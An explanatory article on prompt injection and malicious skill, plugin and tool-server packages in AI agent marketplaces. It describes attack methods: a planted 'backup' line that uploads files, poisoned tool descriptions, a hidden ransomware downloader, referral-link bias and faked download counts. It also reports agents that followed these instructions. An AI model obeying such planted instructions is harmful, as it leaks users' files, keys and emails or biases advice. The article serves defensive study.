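# Prompt injection and malicious skill packages in AI agent marketplaces: how the attacks work and how to defend against them

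## How packages reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, browse the web or send messages for a user. People extend agents with packages, which are add-ons written by someone else, like browser extensions. A package might give the agent a procedure for filling in PDF forms or a connection to a social media account. Strangers publish packages in shared marketplaces, and a user can usually install one with a single command.

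Most of these packages contain written instructions as well as program code. An attacker can put ordinary malware in a script, or write text that leads the agent to send out the user's files, hand over passwords or alter its answers. Security researchers call the second technique prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes a model follow the attacker's instructions.

### One context for everything

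A language model produces each output from its context, which is all the text the agent software gives it at that moment, whoever wrote it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel booking in her email and add it to her calendar. The software assembles a context from the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of the available tools, and her request. The model first outputs a call to the email tool. The software runs the search, adds the messages it found to the context, and passes it all back to the model, which might then call the calendar tool. This repeats until the model answers the user.

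By then, the developer's rules, the user's request, the hotel's text and any text from an installed package are all in one sequence. The software labels passages by origin, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and they influence the model's output but don't fully control it.

### Inside a skill

The most common kind of package is the skill, a format that Anthropic introduced for its Claude models in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, a text document with a short header and instructions in ordinary language. The Agent Skills standard's website also shows optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates.

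An agent loads this material in stages to save space in the context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF documents. When the agent starts, the software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. Text from third-party skills is therefore in the context before the user types anything, even if the user never needs those skills.

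The user then asks for help with a PDF form. The model matches the request to the description and issues a command to read SKILL.md, which loads the full body into the context. The body is usually short. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, measured 11,497 software engineering skills and found an average length of 2,078 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about three pages. The longest was 37,499 tokens.

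Bundled files come last. The PDF skill has a separate document about forms, which the model opens only for a form-filling task, and a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Claude can run that script without loading it into the context. This is efficient, but it lets the agent execute code that the model has never read.

The header may also list tools that the skill's author has approved in advance. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that in at least one major agent, the list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Unlike an app's permissions on a phone, the list there doesn't restrict which tools the skill can use.

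### Tool servers, plugins and hooks

Unlike a skill, which supplies a procedure, a tool server supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The application the user runs is the MCP host. Inside the host, each MCP client maintains a connection to one MCP server, or tool server, which offers tools and data to the agent. The server may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. In either case, the host places the tools' descriptions in the agent's context and later adds the results the tools return.

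Before the protocol, connecting M applications to N tools took up to M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Ten applications and twenty tools could need 200. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the connection once, so the same set needs 30 implementations.

A plugin is an installable bundle that may combine skills, commands, hooks and tool servers. A typical example is *RADAAR*, a ClawHub plugin for managing social media accounts. The user installs it with one command and enters an API key (a password for programs), which gives the agent 94 tools for tasks such as scheduling posts and answering messages. The plugin forwards every call to its maker's MCP server, so someone who reads only the files on her machine would see little of what happens to her data after that.

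A hook is a command that the agent software runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. A script inside a skill normally runs only when the model calls it, so a cautious model may decline to run it, but the agent software runs a hook without any decision by the model.

In a comparison by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 come out safer than the later MCP and skills. The plugins ran on their makers' servers and put no code on the user's machine. Each plugin could perform only the operations it declared, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. But writing one took programming skill, few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. MCP dropped the central review and allowed servers to run locally. Skills went further, since anyone who can write a page of instructions can make one. Much of what made skills popular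 also exposes their users to attack.

### The agents and their marketplaces

Two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, appear throughout the evidence on malicious packages. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which works directly with the files and commands on a developer's computer. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It became well known in January 2026 as Clawdbot. Late that month its developer renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) dates the first discoveries of malicious skills to the last days of January.

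OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, holds both skills and plugins. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old may publish there. The registry keeps every version of a package and shows its downloads and stars. In *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*, Drew describes the assistant itself searching ClawHub for skills, so users don't have to visit the registry. Promotional text on Product Hunt's *ClawHub* page put the registry at more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads in May 2026, without explaining the count.

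The skills.sh directory, run by the cloud-hosting company Vercel, is far larger and serves many agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. Vercel's policy, set out in *About skills.sh*, is to list every public skill that people install with its command-line tool. The author does not have to apply. Vercel counted some 69,000 skills in *Skills Night* and more than 600,000 in *The skills.sh API is now available*. By September 2026, the front page, *The Agent Skills Directory*, showed 1,522,971.

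APIs.io's *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026) reports an analysis by Vercel's Amelia Charles, Andrew Qu and Jonathan Hefner of the first million skills and 280 million installations in Vercel's own directory. The top 375 skills accounted for 62% of installations, and nearly half of all skills had been installed exactly once. Many skills with one installation would be expected if a single installation is enough to create a listing.

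Independent counts show the same rapid growth from a lower base. Pandey and colleagues cite crawls of one marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. They also cite a March 2026 study that found 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub. Totals like these can be inflated because searches return the same skill repeatedly. Cao and colleagues collected 775,790 results from four marketplaces using 110 search terms, but only 25,139 skills remained after they removed duplicates.

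Vendors run marketplaces too. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened one for Claude skills and plugins to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. That plan starts at two people. Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex have all adopted the skill format, so one malicious skill folder can work in several companies' agents.

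### What an agent can reach

Installing a skill amounts to copying its folder to a place where the agent looks. The skill brings no new access with it. It draws on whatever the agent already has, which on a personal computer is often most of what the user has. The security documentation for OpenClaw gives an unusually frank inventory:

- The shell, the program that runs typed commands. The assistant can execute any command there, including one that downloads another program.
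- Files, which it can read and write. On a typical machine these include documents, source code and saved keys.
- The network, both the open web and services on the local network.
- Messaging accounts. An assistant with access to WhatsApp can write to anyone as the user.
- Credentials. OpenClaw keeps its WhatsApp login and its keys for model providers in a folder in the user's home directory.
- Its own records and schedule. Transcripts of past sessions lie on the disk, and the assistant can create timed jobs that go on running after a conversation ends.

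By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. Its developers call this a deliberate choice for an assistant with a single trusted owner. OpenClaw has a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access, but the owner has to turn it on. Plugins run inside OpenClaw's central process, and the developers advise users to treat them as trusted code.

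Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillsMP, in July and August 2026. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could write files, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could access credentials. An honest skill may well need these capabilities, so the percentages give little indication of how many packages are malicious. The team inferred the capabilities mainly by having a language model read each package against an unpublished rubric. The sample also left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody uses, so the results describe the middle of the market.

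Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, says that installing a skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity. That is close to the truth for an assistant with OpenClaw's defaults, but less so elsewhere. Li and colleagues caution against generalizing about how much access skills have. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation modes.

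### Direct and indirect prompt injection

To use this access, an attacker has to get text into the agent's context. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent directly. For example, a guest in a family's group chat might tell the assistant that answers questions there that its old rules no longer apply and that it should post the contents of its owner's documents folder. If the assistant complies, the attack has succeeded without any technical skill. OpenClaw's developers say most failures they see are about this simple, with someone messaging the bot and the bot doing what they asked.

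In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read instead of messaging the agent directly. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe page whose author has added, in type too small to notice, a request that AI assistants forward the reader's latest emails to a certain address. Restricting who may message the agent does not prevent this, because the user gave the agent its task and the attacker's request arrives in a tool result. OpenClaw's documentation lists search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs among the things that can carry such text, and its developers write that prompt injection "is not solved".

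Like the recipe page, a malicious skill is a document through which its author reaches the agent. But the user has installed this document on purpose, as a source of instructions. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) observe in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that an agent typically treats every line of it as an instruction.

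## Why a package can give an agent orders

Most defences against prompt injection rest on the rule that an agent should treat text from outsiders as data and not take orders from it. An email can mention a meeting, but only the user can ask the agent to book it. The rule suits emails and web pages but not skills, because people install a skill so that the agent will follow it. Schmotz and colleagues described this problem in October 2025, when the format was new.

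### Defences built for data

Developers can enforce the rule in several ways. The agent software can put delimiters around outside text to show the model where it starts and stops. Training can teach a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above a tool result. A separate detector can search incoming text for anything that reads like a command. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks through skill files, points out that all these methods assume instructions and data can be separated.

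Delimiters around a SKILL.md file would mark the whole file as text to ignore, including the part the user wanted. An instruction detector would flag nearly every line. Ranking instructions by source works a little better, since a model could let the user's request override a skill that contradicts it. But ranking only settles conflicts, and a careful attacker avoids creating one. If a user asks for a new slide, a line in the skill about backups doesn't contradict the request. Li and colleagues add that the specification gives an activated skill the same authority as system-prompt text, and that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the user.

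Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the typed values through separate channels, so the database cannot run a value as part of the command. Li and colleagues use the comparison to show that skills lack a second channel to keep the author's directions apart from the material the skill works on.

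A defender therefore has to work out which of a skill's instructions are bad. Sometimes this is easy. *SKILL-INJECT* includes 30 malicious insertions that no agent should ever carry out, such as encrypting the user's documents and deleting the originals. Another 41 are right or wrong depending on the circumstances, and these cause most of the difficulty.

### The backup line

In their original demonstration, Schmotz and colleagues took a skill that Anthropic publishes for editing PowerPoint presentations. They added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and included the script, which uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Then they asked Claude Code to change a slide. It changed the slide, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup.

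*SKILL-INJECT* uses the same line, placing it in a list of design principles, after advice on matching colours to content, in a skill of about 253,000 characters. The researchers left the line unchanged and varied the agent's system prompt. One version included a company policy that approved backups to that server and required one after every change. Another included a policy against sending files to unapproved destinations.

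An agent that refuses to upload the file has failed its user under the approving policy, but uploading it is theft under the forbidding one. The benchmark also has a condition with no policy, which its designers call ambiguous. They think the agent should arguably be cautious there, but they don't want to reward one that refuses everything. A home user's agent is in this position if she has never written a policy.

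The forbidding policy doesn't name the server, so the agent has to infer that nobody approved it. The approving policy gives the server's address, but a model may not believe the policy. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to screen a Word-document skill with the same backup line, the model advised against the skill and labelled the company policy a prompt injection attempt. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but an attacker could write a similar notice, and the model had no way to check who wrote this one.

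Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, reach the same conclusion from ordinary documents. Suppose a file contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if she asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They add that even a trusted source has authority only within the limits of the user's task and the governing policy. Someone who installs a presentation skill has agreed to let it direct the editing of presentations, but not to let it decide where copies go.

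### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, the same test results belong in a letter to a patient's doctor but not in one to her employer.

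The theory describes each flow by five features, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to the actions of agents. For the backup line they would come out roughly as follows:

- The sender is whoever originated the request. Here it's the skill's author, although the agent may treat the request as if it came from the user.
- The receiver is whoever runs the server.
- The subject is the person or company that the presentation is about, who may not be the user.
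- The type of information is a complete copy of the file.
- The transmission principle is the condition that permits the flow, such as the user's consent or her employer's approval.

The two policies in *SKILL-INJECT* differ only in that approval, which determines whether the backup is legitimate or theft. Many familiar attacks give false information under one of these headings. Text formatted to look like a system message falsifies the sender, and the claim "this has already been approved" falsifies the permission.

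Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether existing detectors could catch false claims of permission. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising because the detectors were given only the email, and whether the claim was true depended on what the user had authorised. The test used emails rather than skills, and a defence that also had access to the user's request might do better.

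They also argue that no agent can get every such case right. Suppose the backup server belongs to the user's company in one case, and in another an attacker has written exactly the same words. The two cases look identical to the agent, so it must upload with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine backup with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

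The proof covers only situations that the agent can't distinguish, and doesn't show how common they are. An agent can distinguish more situations if it can consult a list of approved servers, verify a signature or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each check covers only some of the claims an attacker can invent.

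### Four carriers

A skill can deliver a harmful instruction or program in four ways, which differ in when they take effect and how much of the attack enters the model's context.

| Carrier | When it takes effect | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Description | From the start of every session, even if the agent never uses the skill | All of it, in the system prompt |
| Body of SKILL.md | When the agent opens the skill for a matching task | All of it |
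| Bundled script | When the agent runs it | Usually only the output |
| Content fetched later | When the skill or its script downloads it | Text that enters the context, but often not code |

The description is the shortest of these and easy to overlook. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers who study the body but skim the header are neglecting the more important part of the file. In *SKILL-INJECT*, an extra sentence in the description made agents more likely to carry out a malicious line in the body, even when the system prompt contained a warning.

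Descriptions also influence which skill an agent picks. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested four models on pairs of skills that did the same job and differed only in the wording of their descriptions. The models chose the reworded version in 77.6% of trials, against the 50% expected if wording made no difference. An attacker could reword a malicious skill's description in the same way so that agents pick it over a legitimate one.

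Text in a skill's body can do harm without giving an order. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists 19 attack methods, one of which uses example code. Agents tend to reproduce example code in their own work, so an insecure example in a programming skill can end up in the software the user is building. The list also describes a special syntax that runs a command as soon as the skill loads.

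A skill can also influence an agent after its task ends. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes skills that put "processing rules" or "important notes" into their results. The results stay in the context, so when the agent moves on to a different skill, the model adjusts its behaviour to fit those rules. Someone investigating the odd behaviour would naturally suspect the second skill instead of the one that supplied the rules.

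Bundled scripts were a more effective carrier than the body in *SKILL-INJECT*, and in many cases the agents ran them without looking inside.

When a package fetches content from an outside address, a reviewer sees only the address, and whoever controls it can change the content. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, or about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. Most of their developers may be honest, but the risk comes from whoever can edit the outside sources.

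### Poisoned tool descriptions

Attackers could hide instructions in tool descriptions before skills existed. The agent security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in MCP in April 2025 and called the technique tool poisoning. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The user saw a tool for addition, while the model received a long description with instructions to first read the user's MCP settings and private login key and pass them along in a spare field called "sidenote".

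When the researchers connected this tool to the programming agent Cursor, Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the tool's server. Cursor did ask for confirmation, but its dialog showed a simplified view of the call that hid the key. The user could approve the addition without knowing that the key would be sent too.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The addition tool's description included a false technical note that all emails had to go to a certain address to avoid delivery problems. Cursor sent the user's emails to that address, even when she had named another recipient. It never had to call the malicious tool, because the description was already in its context. Invariant Labs named this attack shadowing. An activity log would list only the trusted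 email tool, and the wrong address would appear only in the details of the call.

These demonstrations used prepared tools in one application, and Invariant Labs gave no success rates, but they showed that text about a tool can control an agent as effectively as the tool's code. MCP still keeps some separation between the two, because the model calls each tool through fixed fields and MCP's designers meant the description only as documentation. Skills remove even that separation, because a skill is itself documentation written for the agent to follow.

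### Corrupted answers

An attacker can use a package to change what an agent recommends, and profit from that without obtaining files or passwords. On ClawHub, Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that offered advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time an agent used the skill, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The skill then instructed the agent to use the referral links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission.

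The publisher could change the advice users received at any time by editing the list. Ordinary affiliate fraud intercepts a link that someone was already about to click. Here the agent also made the recommendation, and because it looked like an expert comparison, the user had little reason to suspect a paid placement. Unit 42 doesn't say how many people followed the advice or lost money. ClawHub removed the skill after Unit 42 reported it.

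Legitimate businesses have tried something similar without packages. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to bias AI assistants in their favour. They put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this to memory, it could influence answers weeks later. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how often they worked, which varied between assistants and over time.

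Corrupted answers are harder to catch than data theft. A biased recommendation, score or label needs no access to private files and sends nothing out, so a sandbox offers little protection against it. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* describes skills that attach confidence ratings or risk levels to their output, and ranking criteria that look neutral but disadvantage certain kinds of information. An agent that later sorted job applicants or suppliers by those ratings would pass the bias on, even though each step would look reasonable.

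### The consent gap

Agents commonly ask users for permission before running a new skill. Users approve what they can see, but their approval extends to everything the skill does afterwards. Cherny (2025), who works for the network security vendor Cato Networks, calls this the consent gap in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*.

Her demonstration started from Anthropic's GIF Creator skill, which makes animated images. She added a small function that looked like a finishing step for the image but downloaded and ran another program. In a controlled test environment, that program was MedusaLocker, real ransomware that encrypted the files there. The user had approved the skill once and saw no further prompt. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) adds that Claude reviewed the skill's code before running it but couldn't see the code that the skill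 downloaded later. Li and colleagues list the case among seven documented incidents, although it was a test with no victims.

Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on October 30, 2025. The company replied that skills are meant to execute code, that Claude warns users before running one, and that users are responsible for choosing skills they trust. Cherny accepts that skills have to run code, but objects that a single approval lets a skill write files, download programs and open network connections from then on without further approval.

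Li and colleagues describe the gap using two sets. *D* is the set of actions that a skill declares, and *A* is the set of all actions available to the agent. The user thinks she is approving *D*, perhaps reading some pictures and writing an animated one, but she grants *A*, which may include any command her computer can run. An attacker can use the difference between the sets. The grant also carries over to later sessions and stays in force if the skill's contents change.

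Agents that ask for permission more often narrow the gap less than one might hope. In the backup experiment, Claude Code requested permission to use the skill and then twice more to run Python commands. Schmotz and colleagues chose "don't ask again" each time. The backup script was also a Python command, so it ran without another prompt. A user who hadn't chosen that option would presumably have seen one more prompt, for a script with "backup" in its name.

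Limits outside the model worked better in the same study. On Claude's web version, the upload failed because the software allowed connections only to sites that distribute program packages. The team then changed the skill so that Claude's answer included a link containing a password from the presentation. The password would leak only if the user opened the link.

### Is this ordinary supply-chain risk?

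Programmers have installed strangers' code for decades, and attackers have exploited this practice for about as long. SafeDep, which makes a tool for checking packages, argues in its *Agent Skills Threat Model* that people should examine skills as closely as any other open-source package. It lists threats familiar to users of npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Attackers publish under names that resemble popular ones, take over abandoned projects, or wait until a package has users before adding something harmful to it or to a component it depends on.

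For malicious code, this view is largely right. Cherny's ransomware would work much the same way in an ordinary image-editing program with a hidden downloader. The agent's broad access is also less unusual than it seems. Unit 42 contrasts skills with conventional malware, which a language runtime or container often restricts, but install scripts in ordinary packages also run with the user's permissions, as ramimac.me notes. A malicious npm package can therefore do great damage on a developer's laptop without help from an AI.

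Written instructions are harder to check than code. Saha and colleagues describe a "semantic" supply-chain risk, meaning that the wording itself can do harm. Code that uploads a file to an unknown server looks suspicious in most programs, but a request to back up a file looks normal in most manuals. To judge the request, a reviewer needs to know which servers the user's organisation approves, and that information isn't in the package. Li and colleagues see the same obstacle for automated detection, because a skill's short description states its purpose too vaguely to check the rest of the file against it.

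Written instructions can also affect other tools without exploiting any flaw in them. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the documentation of an addition tool redirected a trusted email tool. Conventional components exchange data through defined interfaces, and one component's documentation doesn't affect how another runs. Checking each package separately would miss interactions like the one in the experiment, because they depend on what else the user has installed.

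The established precautions that SafeDep recommends still apply: fixed versions for a skill's components, manual review, scanning, sandboxes and restricted network access. Several of these would have stopped the ransomware or the upload to the outside server, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular backup is legitimate. The agent also needs a rule about where the user's files may go. The user or her employer has to set that rule and keep it where the skill's author can't edit it.

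## Deciding whether to install a package

A marketplace user sees a package's listing before its files. The listing gives a name, a publisher, some counts and perhaps a security badge. How much she should trust the listing depends on how many listed packages are malicious and which parts of a listing an attacker can fake.

### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

Published estimates of the share of packages that are bad range from about one in 600 to nearly one in two. Much of the difference arises because researchers counted different things. A vulnerable package contains a weakness or risky practice that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. A flagged package has triggered a warning from a scanner, a program that checks packages for malicious or risky content. A malicious package is designed to cause harm.

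For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025. They used fixed rules and a language model to search 31,132 of them for 14 vulnerability patterns, and found at least one pattern in 26.1%. The patterns range from alarming ones, such as hidden instructions, to careless ones, such as using an outside component without specifying an exact version, which plenty of honest software does. The team acknowledges that its method can't reliably separate malice from negligence. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work looks like an attack.

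The same study found high-severity patterns, which it describes as "strongly suggesting malicious intent", in 5.2% of skills. The researchers had assigned each pattern a severity in advance, so nobody judged the intent of individual skills. Deliberately unreadable code, for example, always counted as high severity.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Snyk of the 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to February 3, 2026. The scanner reported at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%), but critical issues ranged from password-stealing code to a download from an unfamiliar GitHub user. Snyk's researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9% of the total). They ran out of time before reviewing every flagged skill, so the true number was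 probably higher.

Whether a skill is flagged as suspicious depends heavily on the scanner. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the marketplaces' own scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The twofold gap between ClawHub and skills.sh shrank in the results of a single scanner, made by Cisco, which flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14% on skills.sh. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged the same skill in only 33 cases.

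Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when compared with the GitHub projects they came from. A skill that reads saved passwords is less worrying if it belongs to a password manager. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged cases, so it doesn't estimate how many of all skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, where skills have no GitHub project to compare. An attacker could also write an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill.

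*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Agent Skills in the Wild*, reports the strictest test. In January 2026 the team collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and found 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran each of these for up to a minute in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for attempts to steal these credentials or contact undocumented servers. The behaviour of 762 skills raised some suspicion, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. That is 0.16% of the collection, about a thirtieth of the 5.2% from a month earlier.

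The 0.16% is a minimum. The team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The reviewers also rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. The same rate among all unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills. Another 93% of the rechecked skills contained code that waits for a trigger and didn't run during the one-minute test, so the test couldn't show what that code would do.

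Larger surveys found similar rates. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detection program on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The program flagged 620, and two researchers confirmed 400 of them by hand. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, considered more than 25,000 suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) gives the last figure as one skill in 300.

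| Count | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, two marketplaces, December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Same study | Same sample | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, ClawHub, February 2026 | A critical scanner finding | 13.4% |
| Same study | Same sample | Malice confirmed by hand, review incomplete | 1.9% |
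| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills, two marketplaces, January 2026 | Malice confirmed by running the suspicious skills | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills, seven registries | Flagged, then confirmed by hand | About 0.27% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 skills, first half of 2026 | Blocked as malicious | About 0.33% |

The three large counts put the share of malicious skills between 0.16% and 0.33%, despite their different methods. Snyk's figure of 1.9% comes from one registry during a wave of attacks. Around the same time, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days.

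Some large datasets can't be used to estimate a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, analysed 35,878 skills for *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), but skills submitted to a malware scanner aren't a random sample of what people install. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues released scan results for 67,453 skill versions in *ClawHub Security Signals*, but they did not set out to estimate how many are malicious.

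### From listings to installations

Even an accurate count goes out of date quickly. ClawHub had hosted 3,984 skills in total by February 3, 2026. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 there on March 9, and Saha and colleagues put the figure at about 64,000 in May. ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in half a year, but the number of skills was also growing fast, so the rise doesn't show that a given skill was more likely to be malicious.

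A single attacker can also change the rate of malicious skills by uploading in bulk. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Without that actor, the rate would fall from 0.16% to about 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. A news report cited by Saha and colleagues counted 1,184 malicious skills in one of these campaigns, ClawHavoc.

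Studies also differ in whether they count deleted skills. Snyk included everything ClawHub had ever hosted, although only 8 of the 76 skills it confirmed as malicious were still available when it published. *Agent Skills in the Wild* left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Some of those may have been removed because they contained malware, which would make the study's figure for high-severity patterns too low.

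For a user, the more important gap is between the malicious share of listings and the malicious share of installations. A marketplace might have 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious (0.3%), and a million installations in total. If each malicious skill has five installations, together they account for 0.015% of the total. If one reaches the front page and is installed 20,000 times, their share of installations rises to 2%, even though their share of listings is still 0.3%. Real installations are heavily concentrated, as Vercel's figures for skills.sh showed, so the malicious share of installations depends on whether attackers can get their packages in front of users.

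The risk also grows with each skill installed. Someone who installed 20 skills at random from a collection where one in 300 was malicious would have a 6.5% chance of installing at least one malicious one. People don't choose at random, but they rely on signals that attackers can manipulate.

Skills written without malicious intent also carry some risk. Pandey and colleagues cite a study by Nöther and colleagues of 473 popular skills, most of which would carry out a malicious action under some configuration. The study searched for harmful configurations, so its result doesn't describe an ordinary installation, but it does show that a low rate of malicious authors doesn't guarantee a low rate of dangerous packages.

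### Names and publishers

A familiar or dull name is almost no evidence that a skill is safe. Among the malicious skills confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one called math-calculator opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the user's computer, and one called email secretly sent an attacker a copy of every message. The actor behind more than half of the confirmed cases used a template to produce skills that imitated known brands. Snyk also observed typosquatting, in which an attacker uses a slight misspelling of a popular name.

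An exact name match doesn't show that a skill is the genuine one. Orca Security, which sells cloud security products, tested a prominent skill marketplace that it does not name. Installing a skill there replaced any installed skill with the same name without warning, even one from a different source, so an impostor could replace a trusted skill.

A publisher's name is stronger evidence than a skill's name, but marketplaces vary in how they check it. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require a GitHub login, while skills.sh doesn't require any login. New accounts are also easy to create. Snyk found that attackers republished the same malicious skill under new authors, and that one party generated more than 40 skills following the same pattern.

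Someone else can sometimes take over a genuine publisher's name. skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub for the files. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards the old address to the new one. Unless GitHub has retired the old repository's name, a stranger may be able to register the old account name and put different files at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven repositories open to this takeover. One skill had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. The researchers registered the account names to keep attackers from using them. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores its own copies of skills.

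Attackers can also break into a real developer's account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, discovered by the security company AIR, in which attackers published look-alikes of popular skills. They also used a stolen GitHub access token to place malware in 20 real developers' repositories. Checking only the owner's name would not have exposed the malware in those repositories, because the name was correct.

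### Download counts and stars

Orca's test shows that download counts can be faked. The marketplace counted every installation reported to its server without verifying who had sent the report or whether anyone had installed anything. Orca published a harmless skill, which passed the marketplace's security scan, and then changed the skill's instructions. It sent enough false reports to raise the count to several thousand, and the skill appeared on the marketplace's home page.

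Real users then installed it. The changed instructions had their agents run a harmless command that sent Orca the computer's network address and name, which proved that an attacker could have run something worse. Orca received these reports from users on different networks. The marketplace kept displaying the clean result from before the change until it eventually flagged the skill. This is better evidence than a laboratory simulation because the users were making real decisions, although they hadn't agreed to take part. It doesn't establish how often criminals use the same trick. Snyk separately reports many malicious skills with substantial download counts, but warns that the counts can be inflated.

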